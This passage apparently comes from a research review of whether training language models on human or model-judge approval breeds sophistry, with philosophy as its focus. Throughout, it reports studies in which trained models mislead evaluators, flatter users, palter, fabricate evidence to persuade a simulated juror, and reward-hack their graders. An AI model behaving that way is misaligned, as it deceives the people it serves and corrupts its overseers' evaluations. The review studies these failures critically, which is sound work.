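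Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance level, to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

In a further test, they put both faults back but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The older model or something else they had changed must therefore have contributed to the original reward hacking, which their summary attributes entirely to the two faults. They also count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls. Under the wider definition, which includes flat quality, a policy that keeps guessing while its reward rises is also reward hacking.

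Much of the original experiment remains untested. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, although that model wasn't given the story either. They also didn't retrain on the programming task, where they found that the original code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

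According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors consider the limited information part of the design. People with little time can't check a long text either, and earlier experiments also kept the full story from human judges. They add that many developers lack the largest companies' computing power and so have to shorten texts, and that whether sophistry counts as intended is a matter of degree.

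The point about hurried evaluators has some force, since plenty of real feedback comes from people who check nothing. But the judges in those earlier experiments had other information to help them check arguments. Imitating a hurried evaluator also doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy, which nobody was trying to make realistic in that sense. The 2024 paper didn't mention either restriction, so its readers couldn't weigh them.

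Wen and colleagues showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people, even when those people have three minutes with the source text. In their reading task, however, the policy mostly couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it. Chandna and colleagues showed that when the policy and the reward model both have the facts, training on general human preferences can make the policy considerably more accurate. The increase of about 24 points in accepted errors that Wen and colleagues found is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of a well-built training run. It may be a better guide to philosophy, where no grader has a text in which to look up the answer.

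### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Training on approval has also gone wrong in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

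The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. Before release, automatic tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' approval.

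OpenAI did not report measuring whether the model's answers became less true, and the fault was flattery rather than bad argument. The episode is still relevant because users' approval was both part of the reward and part of the evidence for releasing the model. A developer would have the same problem if it trained a model on readers' ratings of philosophy essays and then asked similar readers whether the essays had improved.

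*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains such cases theoretically. If evaluators tend to prefer answers that accept a question's premise, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement itself. Training a model against that reward may then make it agree with false premises more often. The paper identifies a form of evaluator bias that predicts when the learned reward will favor agreement over correctness.

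### Satisfied customers

A simulated shop allows a direct test of whether satisfaction comes at the expense of truth. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took their title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In their shop, a customer looks for a product with a particular feature and can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of the products' features, though for some products the relevant entry is missing. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction, and used a model judge to record what the assistant said about the cheapest product. For Llama 3 8B, the share of answers claiming that the product had the wanted feature changed as follows:

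| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant recommended the product for the feature in most cases, whatever the table showed. Training had favored good news, which the customer had no way to check. Unlike the reading experiment, this one gave the assistant the relevant fact in two of the three conditions, so the shortened stories can't fully explain why training on approval produces false claims. But false claims rose most in the condition where the fact was missing.

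Liang and colleagues also tested whether training had confused the model about the facts. They asked it about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. After training, its claims to customers depended much less on those probabilities. They conclude that the model had largely kept track of the truth but stopped reporting it reliably.

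The most harmful habit after training was what Liang and colleagues call paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. For example, an assistant can praise a fund's past returns and leave out its high risks. Paltering's estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled during training, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same. An essay can palter by accurately describing the strongest arguments for its thesis and leaving out the best objection.

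The four kinds of misleading language that Liang and colleagues tracked increased by 27 to 58% in the shopping test, but by only 8 to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistants. This suggests that most of what the models learned was specific to pleasing customers.

### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to compete for an audience's preference rather than to satisfy an evaluator. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose the better of two messages. Training made the models more likely to write messages like the winners. One version of the training also taught them to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou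 instructed the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material.

The paper's abstract reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%. But that is a relative increase from a very low starting point. With the version of training that used the audience's comments, the share of messages with problems changed as follows:

| Message and problem | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
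|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.91% to 1.27% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Campaign statement contains disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media post contains disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% | 7.78% to 5.53% |

Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less accurate but won barely more often. El and Zou call the loss of honesty consistent, and most of their measurements did show a loss, but the changes were generally small.

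Human participants also compared pitches from Llama before and after it was trained to please a simulated audience, and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). A policy can therefore become more persuasive to people without any human feedback during training, and the same could happen when only a model judge grades philosophy essays.

### Persuading people about politics

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The model's ratings on a sample of claims agreed closely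 with those of professional fact-checkers.

One method was to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one to send. This selected for persuasion without changing the persuading model. With open-weight models, participants moved 2.32 points further toward the model's position, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. When the models were instead trained to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points and persuasion didn't clearly change.

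Falsehoods don't seem to persuade better than truths. The conversations that changed people's minds most contained many factual claims, whether true or false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that models trying to include more facts run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

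The medical models trained on rubrics also became less accurate as they included more in their answers. A philosophy essay could become more persuasive and less reliable in the same way, even if none of its arguments were deliberately bad.

Optimizing for persuasion doesn't always work. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how texts from differently trained models changed the attitudes of 835 Americans on ten political questions. They first trained a small model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests to persuade. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with that model. A final stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. The study did not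 measure accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with gains in persuasion from a reward model and almost none from imitation. Which method makes a model more persuasive probably depends a good deal on the data and on how strongly the training optimizes for persuasion.

### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used persuasion as the reward in full reinforcement learning, whereas in the political conversations the reward model was used only to choose among replies. Their cases came from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The policy played a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and another model played a juror who reported the probability of voting to convict after each of three exchanges. The reward was the increase in that probability,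 plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers could use a model to check whether the prosecutor had invented any.

When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of two policies raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The larger policy raised it by 37 points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The policies fabricated less when the juror began undecided, apparently because honest arguments were more often enough. The trained policies also invented more in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

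Fabrication, misrepresenting evidence and pressuring the juror to change position were among the strategies most strongly associated with convincing them. Logical argument was also associated with success, so honest persuasion would have earned reward too. The association with fabrication conflicts with the political experiments, where telling a model to fabricate didn't make it more convincing to people. A simulated juror may be easier to fool with invented evidence, so the sixfold increase might not occur with a human juror.

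Wei and colleagues then asked the policies whether the invented claims were true. As training went on, the policies became worse at recognizing them as false, and they did even worse when asked in the middle of the trial. In the simulated shop, by contrast, the model's answers to neutral questions suggested that it had retained the facts. The difference may come from the tasks or from how the questions were asked. Either way, a definition of sophistry that required the model to recognize that its argument was bad would exclude some of the prosecutor's most effective falsehoods.

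Penalizing dishonest or coercive tactics cut their number by more than half, but the policies then gained much less persuasive power from training. Coercion fell more than distortion of the evidence. The measured improvement may be too large, because the same model served as the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the violations afterwards. Some violations may have become harder for it to detect instead of disappearing.

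Another attempt trained the policies to identify fabricated evidence while still rewarding them for persuasion. They became almost perfect at identifying it but used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before. Teaching a model to find equivocation in other people's essays might likewise do little to reduce equivocation in its own if equivocal essays still earned higher grades.

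## An experiment that rewarded the quality of moral arguments

The prosecutor earned its reward by changing a juror's mind, whether or not its arguments were good. A developer who wanted good philosophy would reward good arguments instead. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, tried this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas and rewarded the arguments a model judge preferred. They expected that learning to argue better would also improve the model's moral judgment. Its verdicts became firmer, but its moral judgment didn't improve.

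### Dilemmas from four novels

If a dilemma allows an easy compromise, a policy can do well by recommending that everyone get what they want. To exclude such dilemmas, the researchers used a logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together. A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, found dilemmas in *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* and translated each into a description of the situation and two duties. The solver then checked that either duty could be fulfilled in that situation, but not both. Of 185 dilemmas, 156 passed.

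The solver checks only the translation, and that translation can be wrong. The instructions to the larger model include a worked example about a man who steals bread for a starving child, in which one duty requires the theft and the other forbids it. The example lists the theft as a fixed fact, which makes the second duty impossible to fulfill, so the example would fail the solver's test.

The solver also can't determine which duty should take priority, because the translation treats every duty as absolute. It can't represent the claim that feeding a child matters more than obeying the law. Only the judge assessed how the policy resolved the conflict.

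Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, one for each ethical framework: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. Each of the resulting 780 prompts instructed the policy to resolve the dilemma "strictly through the framework" named in the prompt and to give a clear recommendation.

### Fifty-six comparisons per prompt

The policy was Gemma-4 E4B, which the paper calls 4B. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, reasoning privately before each one. The same model then judged the answers, so the judge changed as the policy trained. It compared every pair in both orders, for 56 comparisons per prompt.

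The judge's instructions contained 15 questions under three headings. The logic questions covered whether the premises were believable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. The rhetoric questions covered whether the argument would persuade its audience and make its author credible. The dialectic questions covered whether the argument helped to resolve the issue and answered foreseeable objections. The judge named a winner under each heading and an overall winner, but only the overall verdict counted toward the reward.

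If the judge changed its mind when the two answers swapped places, the pair counted as a tie. The program then estimated a strength $s$ for each answer with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}$$

The number $\nu$ is greater than 1 and makes room for ties. If it were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie the rest. The reward was the answer's strength minus a penalty for length:

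$$r_i = s_i - 0.30 \cdot \frac{|y_i| - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the answer's length, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths in its group. An answer one standard deviation longer than average therefore lost 0.30.

Each answer's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. Unlike standard GRPO, this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so small differences in reward stay small. With the two invented essays on promises to the dead, that division made it irrelevant whether the judge caught the equivocation, but it would have mattered under the method used here.

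Training adjusted only how the policy wrote its visible answers, because rewards can distort its private reasoning too. The run made two passes through the prompts in 48 steps and took about 24 hours.

### How far the judge agreed with people

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of short arguments that people had already rated. "Close" pairs had nearly equal human ratings, and "clear" pairs had very different ones. The researchers also tested the larger Gemma model, which never supplied rewards.

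| | 4B judge | 31B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people on close pairs | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreed with people on clear pairs | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Agreed with people on all pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Gave no stable verdict | 33.5% | 10.7% |

The agreement figures leave out pairs without a stable verdict. Across all pairs, the small judge picked the argument people preferred about 52% of the time and the other one about 14% of the time, and had no stable verdict on the rest.

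The training comparisons were probably more like the close pairs than the clear ones, since all eight answers in a group came from the same model and prompt. The judge agreed with people on close pairs barely more often than it would have by chance. But human ratings of nearly equal arguments are noisy, so even an excellent judge would score poorly on these pairs.

A bigger concern is that the human ratings may not measure how sound the reasoning is. They come from *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), in which the people writing the arguments were told that a high-quality argument was one that somebody preparing a speech would probably use as it stood. A speechwriter might use a catchy fallacy. The arguments were also only 35 to 210 characters long, which leaves little room for a term to change its meaning unnoticed. The test shows that the judge's judgments broadly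 match people's taste in short arguments, but it is weaker evidence that the judge can assess reasoning in answers of several hundred words.

On a separate set of expert ratings, the 31B judge agreed with three experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. That is encouraging for the 31B judge, but the paper reports no such comparison for the small judge that gave the rewards.

The small judge might also have been rewarding rhetoric. On the short arguments, its overall verdict matched its rhetoric verdict 93.7% of the time and its logic verdict 82.4%. In nearly all the mismatches with logic, the logic verdict was undecided. On the policy's own answers, however, the overall reward correlated more strongly with the logic verdicts (0.68 on average) than with the rhetoric verdicts (0.53), and most strongly with the dialectic verdicts (0.94).

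This makes it less likely that the policy was rewarded only for eloquence, but it doesn't show that the judge recognized good reasoning, because the correlations compare the judge's verdicts with one another. If the judge rates a fallacy as a good inference, its logic verdict and its overall verdict will both be wrong, as Claude Opus 4's ratings were for the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. The dialectic heading also covers whether the audience would accept the argument and its framing, so a reward that follows dialectic may still partly follow expected approval.

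### More "must" and less "because"

To see what the reward encouraged, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared 101 features of the policy's answers to the same prompts on the first and second passes. They also trained two variants of the model, and 58 features changed in the same direction in all three runs.

The words of obligation "must" and "should" changed most, becoming more common by about one standard deviation, or about a quarter of one after adjusting for longer answers. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, while "thus" became more common. Sentences got shorter, and bullet points and bold text became more common. For example, the first-pass version of an answer about execution included an explanation that people have dignity because they are rational agents who can give themselves the moral law. The second-pass version included the assertion that "we must move beyond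 sentimentality" and calculations of social benefit.

The judge rewarded much of this style. Within a group of eight answers, those with more "must" and "should" tended to earn more reward, the strongest positive association of any feature. About half of the 58 features were clearly associated with reward, and 82% of those changed during training in the direction that earned more. Bullet points also became more common, even though answers with more of them earned slightly less, so some changes had other causes.

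The style was much the same under all five frameworks. The policy didn't drift toward one moral theory, and it even used less Kantian vocabulary when told to argue as a Kantian.

Answers also grew from about 780 to 1,078 words despite the length penalty. The penalty compares an answer only with the others in its group of eight, so it can't stop all of them from getting longer together. A developer who wants short essays would need to penalize length relative to a fixed target.

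The change fits the earlier prediction that training on philosophy would quickly favor a confident tone. It is harder to say whether the arguments got worse, because the researchers had no human evaluators read them. "Because" introduces a reason and "though" often concedes a difficulty, so using them less could mean that the policy gave fewer reasons and addressed fewer objections. But a writer can give a reason without "because", and "thus" also marks an inference. "Can", "may" and "might" became more common too, so the policy hadn't simply become dogmatic.

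### Firmer verdicts without better judgment

Instead, the researchers tested the policy's moral judgments on three existing benchmarks. MoralChoice presents a dilemma with two options and then swaps their order, which shouldn't affect the verdict. ELEPHANT uses posts from people seeking everyday advice. The model reads each conflict from both sides and counts as sycophantic if it sides with the narrator both times. ELEPHANT also measures whether the model accepts the user's framing. Suppose someone asks how to tell their sister that a promise to their dead father no longer matters. A model accepts the framing if it helps word the message without asking whether the promise still matters. In the third benchmark, MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options.

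The researchers also gave the untrained model four examples of good answers in its prompt, chosen to target the weakness being tested.

| | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of options (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sided with the narrator both times | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
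| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable test |

Training more than halved the number of verdicts that changed with the order of the options. This is an improvement, because a verdict that depends on which option comes first can't be based on reasons. But a model can be consistently wrong, and the other results suggest that this model's judgment was no better, since it sided with narrators about as often as before and did slightly worse on fables.

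The rise in accepted framing is hard to measure precisely because the rate depends heavily on which model grades the answers. The figures in the table come from the tested models grading their own answers. When the larger Gemma model did the grading, the rate also rose, but from 54.3% to 58.6%, which is very different from the levels in the table. The verdict changes, sycophancy results and fable scores don't have this problem, because they don't depend on grades from a model.

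Four targeted examples made verdicts more consistent than the whole training run did and, unlike training, reduced sycophancy. But they also made the model accept the user's framing far more often and call 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5 without examples. Even four random examples lowered the share of changed verdicts to 4.3%, while the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing rose to 81.4%, so a model can evidently give steadier verdicts without reasoning any better.

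Consistency in one task didn't carry over to another either. When the trained model went back to judging pairs of short arguments, its verdicts depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. It failed to reach a stable verdict on 47.3% of pairs, counting explicit ties. When it did reach one, it agreed with people about as often as before.

### Synthetic dilemmas and trained reasoning

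One variant replaced the dilemmas from novels with dilemmas invented by a model. The other trained the private reasoning along with the visible answers. Both kept nearly all of the gain in consistency but were more sycophantic than the main run, by 4.6 and 3.7 percentage points.

The invented dilemmas produced most features of the style nearly as strongly, so the policy didn't learn its use of "must" from nineteenth-century novelists. The style more likely came from the judge. But the policy always served as its own judge, so the experiment can't show whether a separate judge would have rewarded the same style.

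Training the private reasoning reduced the change in style and recovered about two points of accuracy on the fables, though accuracy remained below its starting level. It also made the model accept the user's framing more often. In the main run, private reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words on the training prompts, but the variant provides evidence against this as the cause of the lower fable scores. It scored higher on the fables even though its reasoning there was slightly shorter.

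### Sophistry or advocacy

The experiment doesn't directly demonstrate a drift toward sophistry. Tournament rewards are relative, so they can't show whether the answers improved overall, even by the judge's standards. The benchmarks measured the policy's judgments, not its arguments. No human evaluator read the arguments, so nobody knows whether the bad ones became more convincing.

The experiment undermines the assumption that rewarding arguments a judge finds good will also produce good judgment. The judge might have rewarded arguments that only sounded better. Or the arguments might really have improved without helping the policy decide what was right, just as a barrister can get better at presenting cases without getting better at telling who is guilty.

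The design of the prompts makes the second possibility plausible. Every prompt assigned a moral framework and told the policy to argue strictly within it. The policy never had to evaluate whether the framework was right, so it practiced reasoning from premises it was given. This could also explain why it accepted users' framing more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to take the easiest premise to use, which is the one in the prompt. They haven't tested it. Training a policy without assigned frameworks would help separate the effects of the prompts and the reward.

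The researchers warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance. For a philosophy model, that risk seems at least as serious as the small loss of accuracy. If a model can write an equally confident essay for any position, its essays do little to show readers which position has the better reasons.

The effects are also small enough to warrant caution, although the 3.1-point fall on the fables is larger than chance variation among the fables would explain. Choosing a fable's moral tests interpretation more than philosophical soundness. The policy was small, each version had a single run, and training lasted 48 steps, compared with hundreds in the medical runs. A longer run, or one with the 31B model as a fixed judge, might give better or worse results.

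### Other training on moral reasoning

Two other projects from 2026 rewarded moral reasoning, but neither shows whether the arguments became sounder. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) trained models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate with the other or exploit them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' moral reasoning from 0 to 4, and Singh added the grade to their reward from the game.

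After this training, a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no ethics questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. A version rewarded for moral moves but not graded on its reasoning also fell to 66.5%, so grading the arguments can't fully explain the drop. Of two smaller models, one improved slightly and the other didn't change. Singh suspects that small models may learn to use moral language without behaving more morally, and notes that nobody had checked the judge against human moral judgments.

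In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge model to imitate GPT-5's verdicts on rubrics that people had written for moral dilemmas. Its verdicts matched GPT-5's 87% of the time on practical dilemmas, but only 69% of the time on questions that required reasoning within a given ethical theory. The best training method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.37 to 0.67 on the practical dilemmas and from 0.45 to 0.76 on the theoretical ones.

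Those gains are large, but they were measured with the same benchmark's rubrics that supplied the reward, so we can't tell whether the reasoning improved or the answers just covered more of what the rubrics score. Zhang and colleagues also mapped the meaning of high-scoring answers and found them more alike than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems. They conclude that training on moral reasoning doesn't need special methods to preserve variety. But the similarity may also mean that the rubrics reward one standard way of discussing a dilemma, just as the Gemma judge rewarded one style under five moral theories.

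### Training against fallacies

An older project, described in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024), targeted bad reasoning directly. The researchers had ChatGPT write 7,872 fallacious arguments and pair them with reasonable ones on the same topics, then trained 7-billion-parameter models to prefer the reasonable versions. The method they proposed also trained the models to identify the type of fallacy. GPT-4 counted the fallacies in the models' arguments, and human annotators' majority judgment matched GPT-4's in 95.5% of the sample they checked. Of the training runs discussed here, this one comes closest to having an independent check on soundness.

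With their method, the share of Llama 2's arguments that contained a fallacy fell from 34.5% to 17%. All of the improvement came from faulty generalizations, which fell from 27.5% to 7%. Other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%. That rise may be chance, but we would expect it if training against the most common fallacy did not reduce the others. The arguments were also only 5 to 20 words long, so they are weak evidence about mistakes that develop over several pages.

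As in the DeepMind study, a better prompt helped considerably without training. On a separate set of 100 topics, the original Llama 2's fallacy rate fell from 55% to 21% when the prompt included a definition of fallacies, two examples and an instruction to avoid fallacies.

Training helped less reliably on 100 topics from another source. The two best methods reduced the share of arguments with fallacies from 58% to 44% and 45%. With direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse texts, the share was 61%, and appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 16%. The small overall rise in fallacies could easily be chance. But GPT-4 preferred these arguments to the starting model's on 59% of topics, so its preference must have rested on something other than a reduction in fallacies.

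## Why philosophy gives a grader so little correction

People could check GPT-4's count of fallacies because the arguments were so short. A philosophy essay that fools its grader rarely gets such a check. If a model judge gives full marks to a faulty program, the developer learns of the mistake when the program fails. But when the judge gives full marks to a bad argument that nobody can wrong the dead, only another reader's objection can reveal the mistake, and somebody then has to judge that objection.

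This seems to make philosophy especially vulnerable to training on grades. The degree depends on how well people and models can judge arguments without an answer key, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

### How philosophers reject a theory

Philosophy does have tests of its own. Suppose a philosopher proposes that knowledge is true belief held for good reason. A critic describes a person who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person's belief is true and held for good reason, but most of us wouldn't say the person knows the time. Philosophers call such counterexamples Gettier cases, and Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) uses them to illustrate how philosophy usually works. Philosophers weigh their intuitions about cases against the simplicity and appeal of a general theory, and revise one or the other until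 the two fit together.

The stopped clock example does test a theory, but only if readers share the verdict about the clock. A defender can keep the theory and reject the verdict, whereas a programmer can't dismiss a crash in the same way. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, often reject such verdicts. When a critic describes a surgeon who kills one patient to save five, some of them answer that our horror at the killing is a poor guide to whether it is wrong.

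Logic offers firmer checks where a question is partly mathematical. Cooper and colleagues give the example of voting. A proof can show whether a set of requirements for a voting rule contradicts itself, but not which requirements the rule ought to meet. They call questions of the second kind "conceptual", because nobody has access to the correct answer or an agreed method of finding it, though arguments can still bring progress.

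Forecasts can also be hard to check quickly, since nobody in 2025 could test one about 2027. But as Carlsmith points out, forecasting has ways around this, such as grading predictions about the nearer future. Philosophy, and ethics above all, has no such substitute. We can watch philosophers move toward a consensus over the years, but we would have to do more philosophy to judge whether the consensus is right.

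### Six-fingered hands

If a developer replaced the model judges with professional philosophers who rated every essay, training would reward whatever philosophers find convincing. That is a much better target than what convinces a hurried reader, because a philosopher will usually catch the shift in the meaning of "own desires" that makes everybody look selfish. But only the errors that philosophers catch would lose reward. After enough training, the remaining errors would mostly be ones philosophers can't see, and the developer would have no better judges to find them.

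Human philosophers also learn from the approval of teachers and referees, and their subject hasn't become sophistry. But they get that approval only occasionally, and most of them presumably also want to be right. A policy gets a score for every essay and learns only from those scores.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai, who is self-taught in AI and philosophy, compared the difficulty to image generators' trouble with hands, which at the time they often drew with four or six fingers. Dai expected developers to solve this eventually, because anyone can see that a hand is wrong, people understand how hands work, and more photographs are easy to take. Image generators did get much better at hands, as Dai later noted. In philosophy, good examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody has a clear account of what makes philosophy good, and it is hard to tell whether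 a model is improving.

One commenter suggested that the same programs' landscapes were just as faulty, but that people don't notice what is wrong with a landscape. Dai doubted it. If it were true, landscapes would be a better comparison for philosophy than hands, because the faults in a bad essay would be harder to notice than a sixth finger.

Dai also fears that developers will optimize AI systems for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments. Another commenter replied that philosophy is a special case of a general problem, since training on approval could also produce economic policies that look good but turn out badly. The commenter thought researchers should therefore work on rewarding honesty and competence in every subject. The commenter also expected people to notice if an AI system was bad at philosophy and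 to keep power away from it, just as nobody would employ one as a mathematician if it was bad at mathematics.

Dai answered that the world can probably recover from bad economic policies. That addresses how much harm the errors do, but the objection was partly about whether anyone would notice them. A more direct answer is that bad economic policies eventually show up as inflation or unemployment, even if economists argue about the causes, and that people can tell which systems are bad at mathematics by checking their proofs. The commenter is right that the problem is general, but it is worse in philosophy because so little happens afterwards to expose a mistake.

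### Slower progress where nobody can check

If checks matter, AI systems should improve more slowly on tasks that lack them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents.

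According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people when METR, an evaluation organization, had them score philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

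Both results fit the idea that training works best where there is something to check against. They are much weaker evidence of sophistry, because a model can be mediocre at philosophy without being misleading. The rejected papers count a little against Dai, since they show that experts can still recognize bad open-ended work. But the agents that wrote them had presumably not been trained on the reviewers' verdicts. The worry about philosophy is that experts might no longer recognize bad work after a policy has spent thousands of steps learning what they approve of.

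### A story that nobody can supply

Chandna and colleagues pointed out in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment was never given the story that would have settled the question. A philosophy grader might always lack the evidence to settle a question.

Some philosophical premises, such as the claim that the dead have interests, can't be settled with any information people now have. A grader can read the whole essay and still be unable to check them. Chandna and colleagues could fix the reading experiment by supplying the full story, but no developer can supply a document that settles whether the dead have interests.

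But many faults in a philosophical argument are visible in the essay itself. A reader can discover from the essay alone that "interests" has changed its meaning, or that the answer to an objection misses the point, whereas an evaluator without the story can't tell an invented quotation from a real one. When checking inferences, a philosophy grader is more like the human evaluators in the reading experiment, who had the passage but little time to use it. Better judges and more time should help here, as in any other subject.

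A developer can also give a grader some of the background it lacks. One position in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique of it relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. The deaf child isn't worse off, since otherwise a different child would have been born. Many people find this view compelling at first, so a rater who considers only the two texts should score the critique fairly high. A rater who also considers the well-known arguments against the view should score the critique lower. The raters didn't always agree on how much of this background to assume. A model judge given the main arguments from the literature along with the essay would be a bit closer to a reader who knows the debate.

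It was also easy to confirm that the repair to the reading experiment had worked, because there was an answer key. A developer who gave a philosophy judge more background would see the scores change but couldn't measure whether the essays were closer to the truth. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious when the policy answered nearly every question with the same letter, and a philosophy policy that answered "yes" to everything would also look odd. But a policy that defended a plausible mixture of theses wouldn't attract attention, even if those theses were false.

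### Agreeing about arguments but not conclusions

In a comment under *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai argued that much of human philosophy has to be wrong because people disagree so much, even within analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. Dai also doubted that human evaluations would remain safe once a far more capable system optimized against them.

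Cooper and colleagues accept that nobody can settle the big questions but think people can still evaluate arguments about them. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob considers two objections. One is that it conflicts with our intuitions in cases where someone must harm one person to save several others. The other is that it has trouble with infinite amounts of welfare. We can compare these objections without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't already dealt with them. The infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice proposed her theory only for finite cases. The intuition objection is more central to the theory, but it will always depend on intuitions, whereas Bob can easily make the infinity objection very hard to dispute.

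They also observe that philosophers on opposite sides of a debate often agree about which arguments are important, and that this is why textbooks mainly teach arguments. That is true, but an important argument can be unsound. Textbooks still discuss Anselm's eleventh-century argument that the greatest conceivable being must exist, since otherwise we could conceive of a greater one, though most philosophers think it fails.

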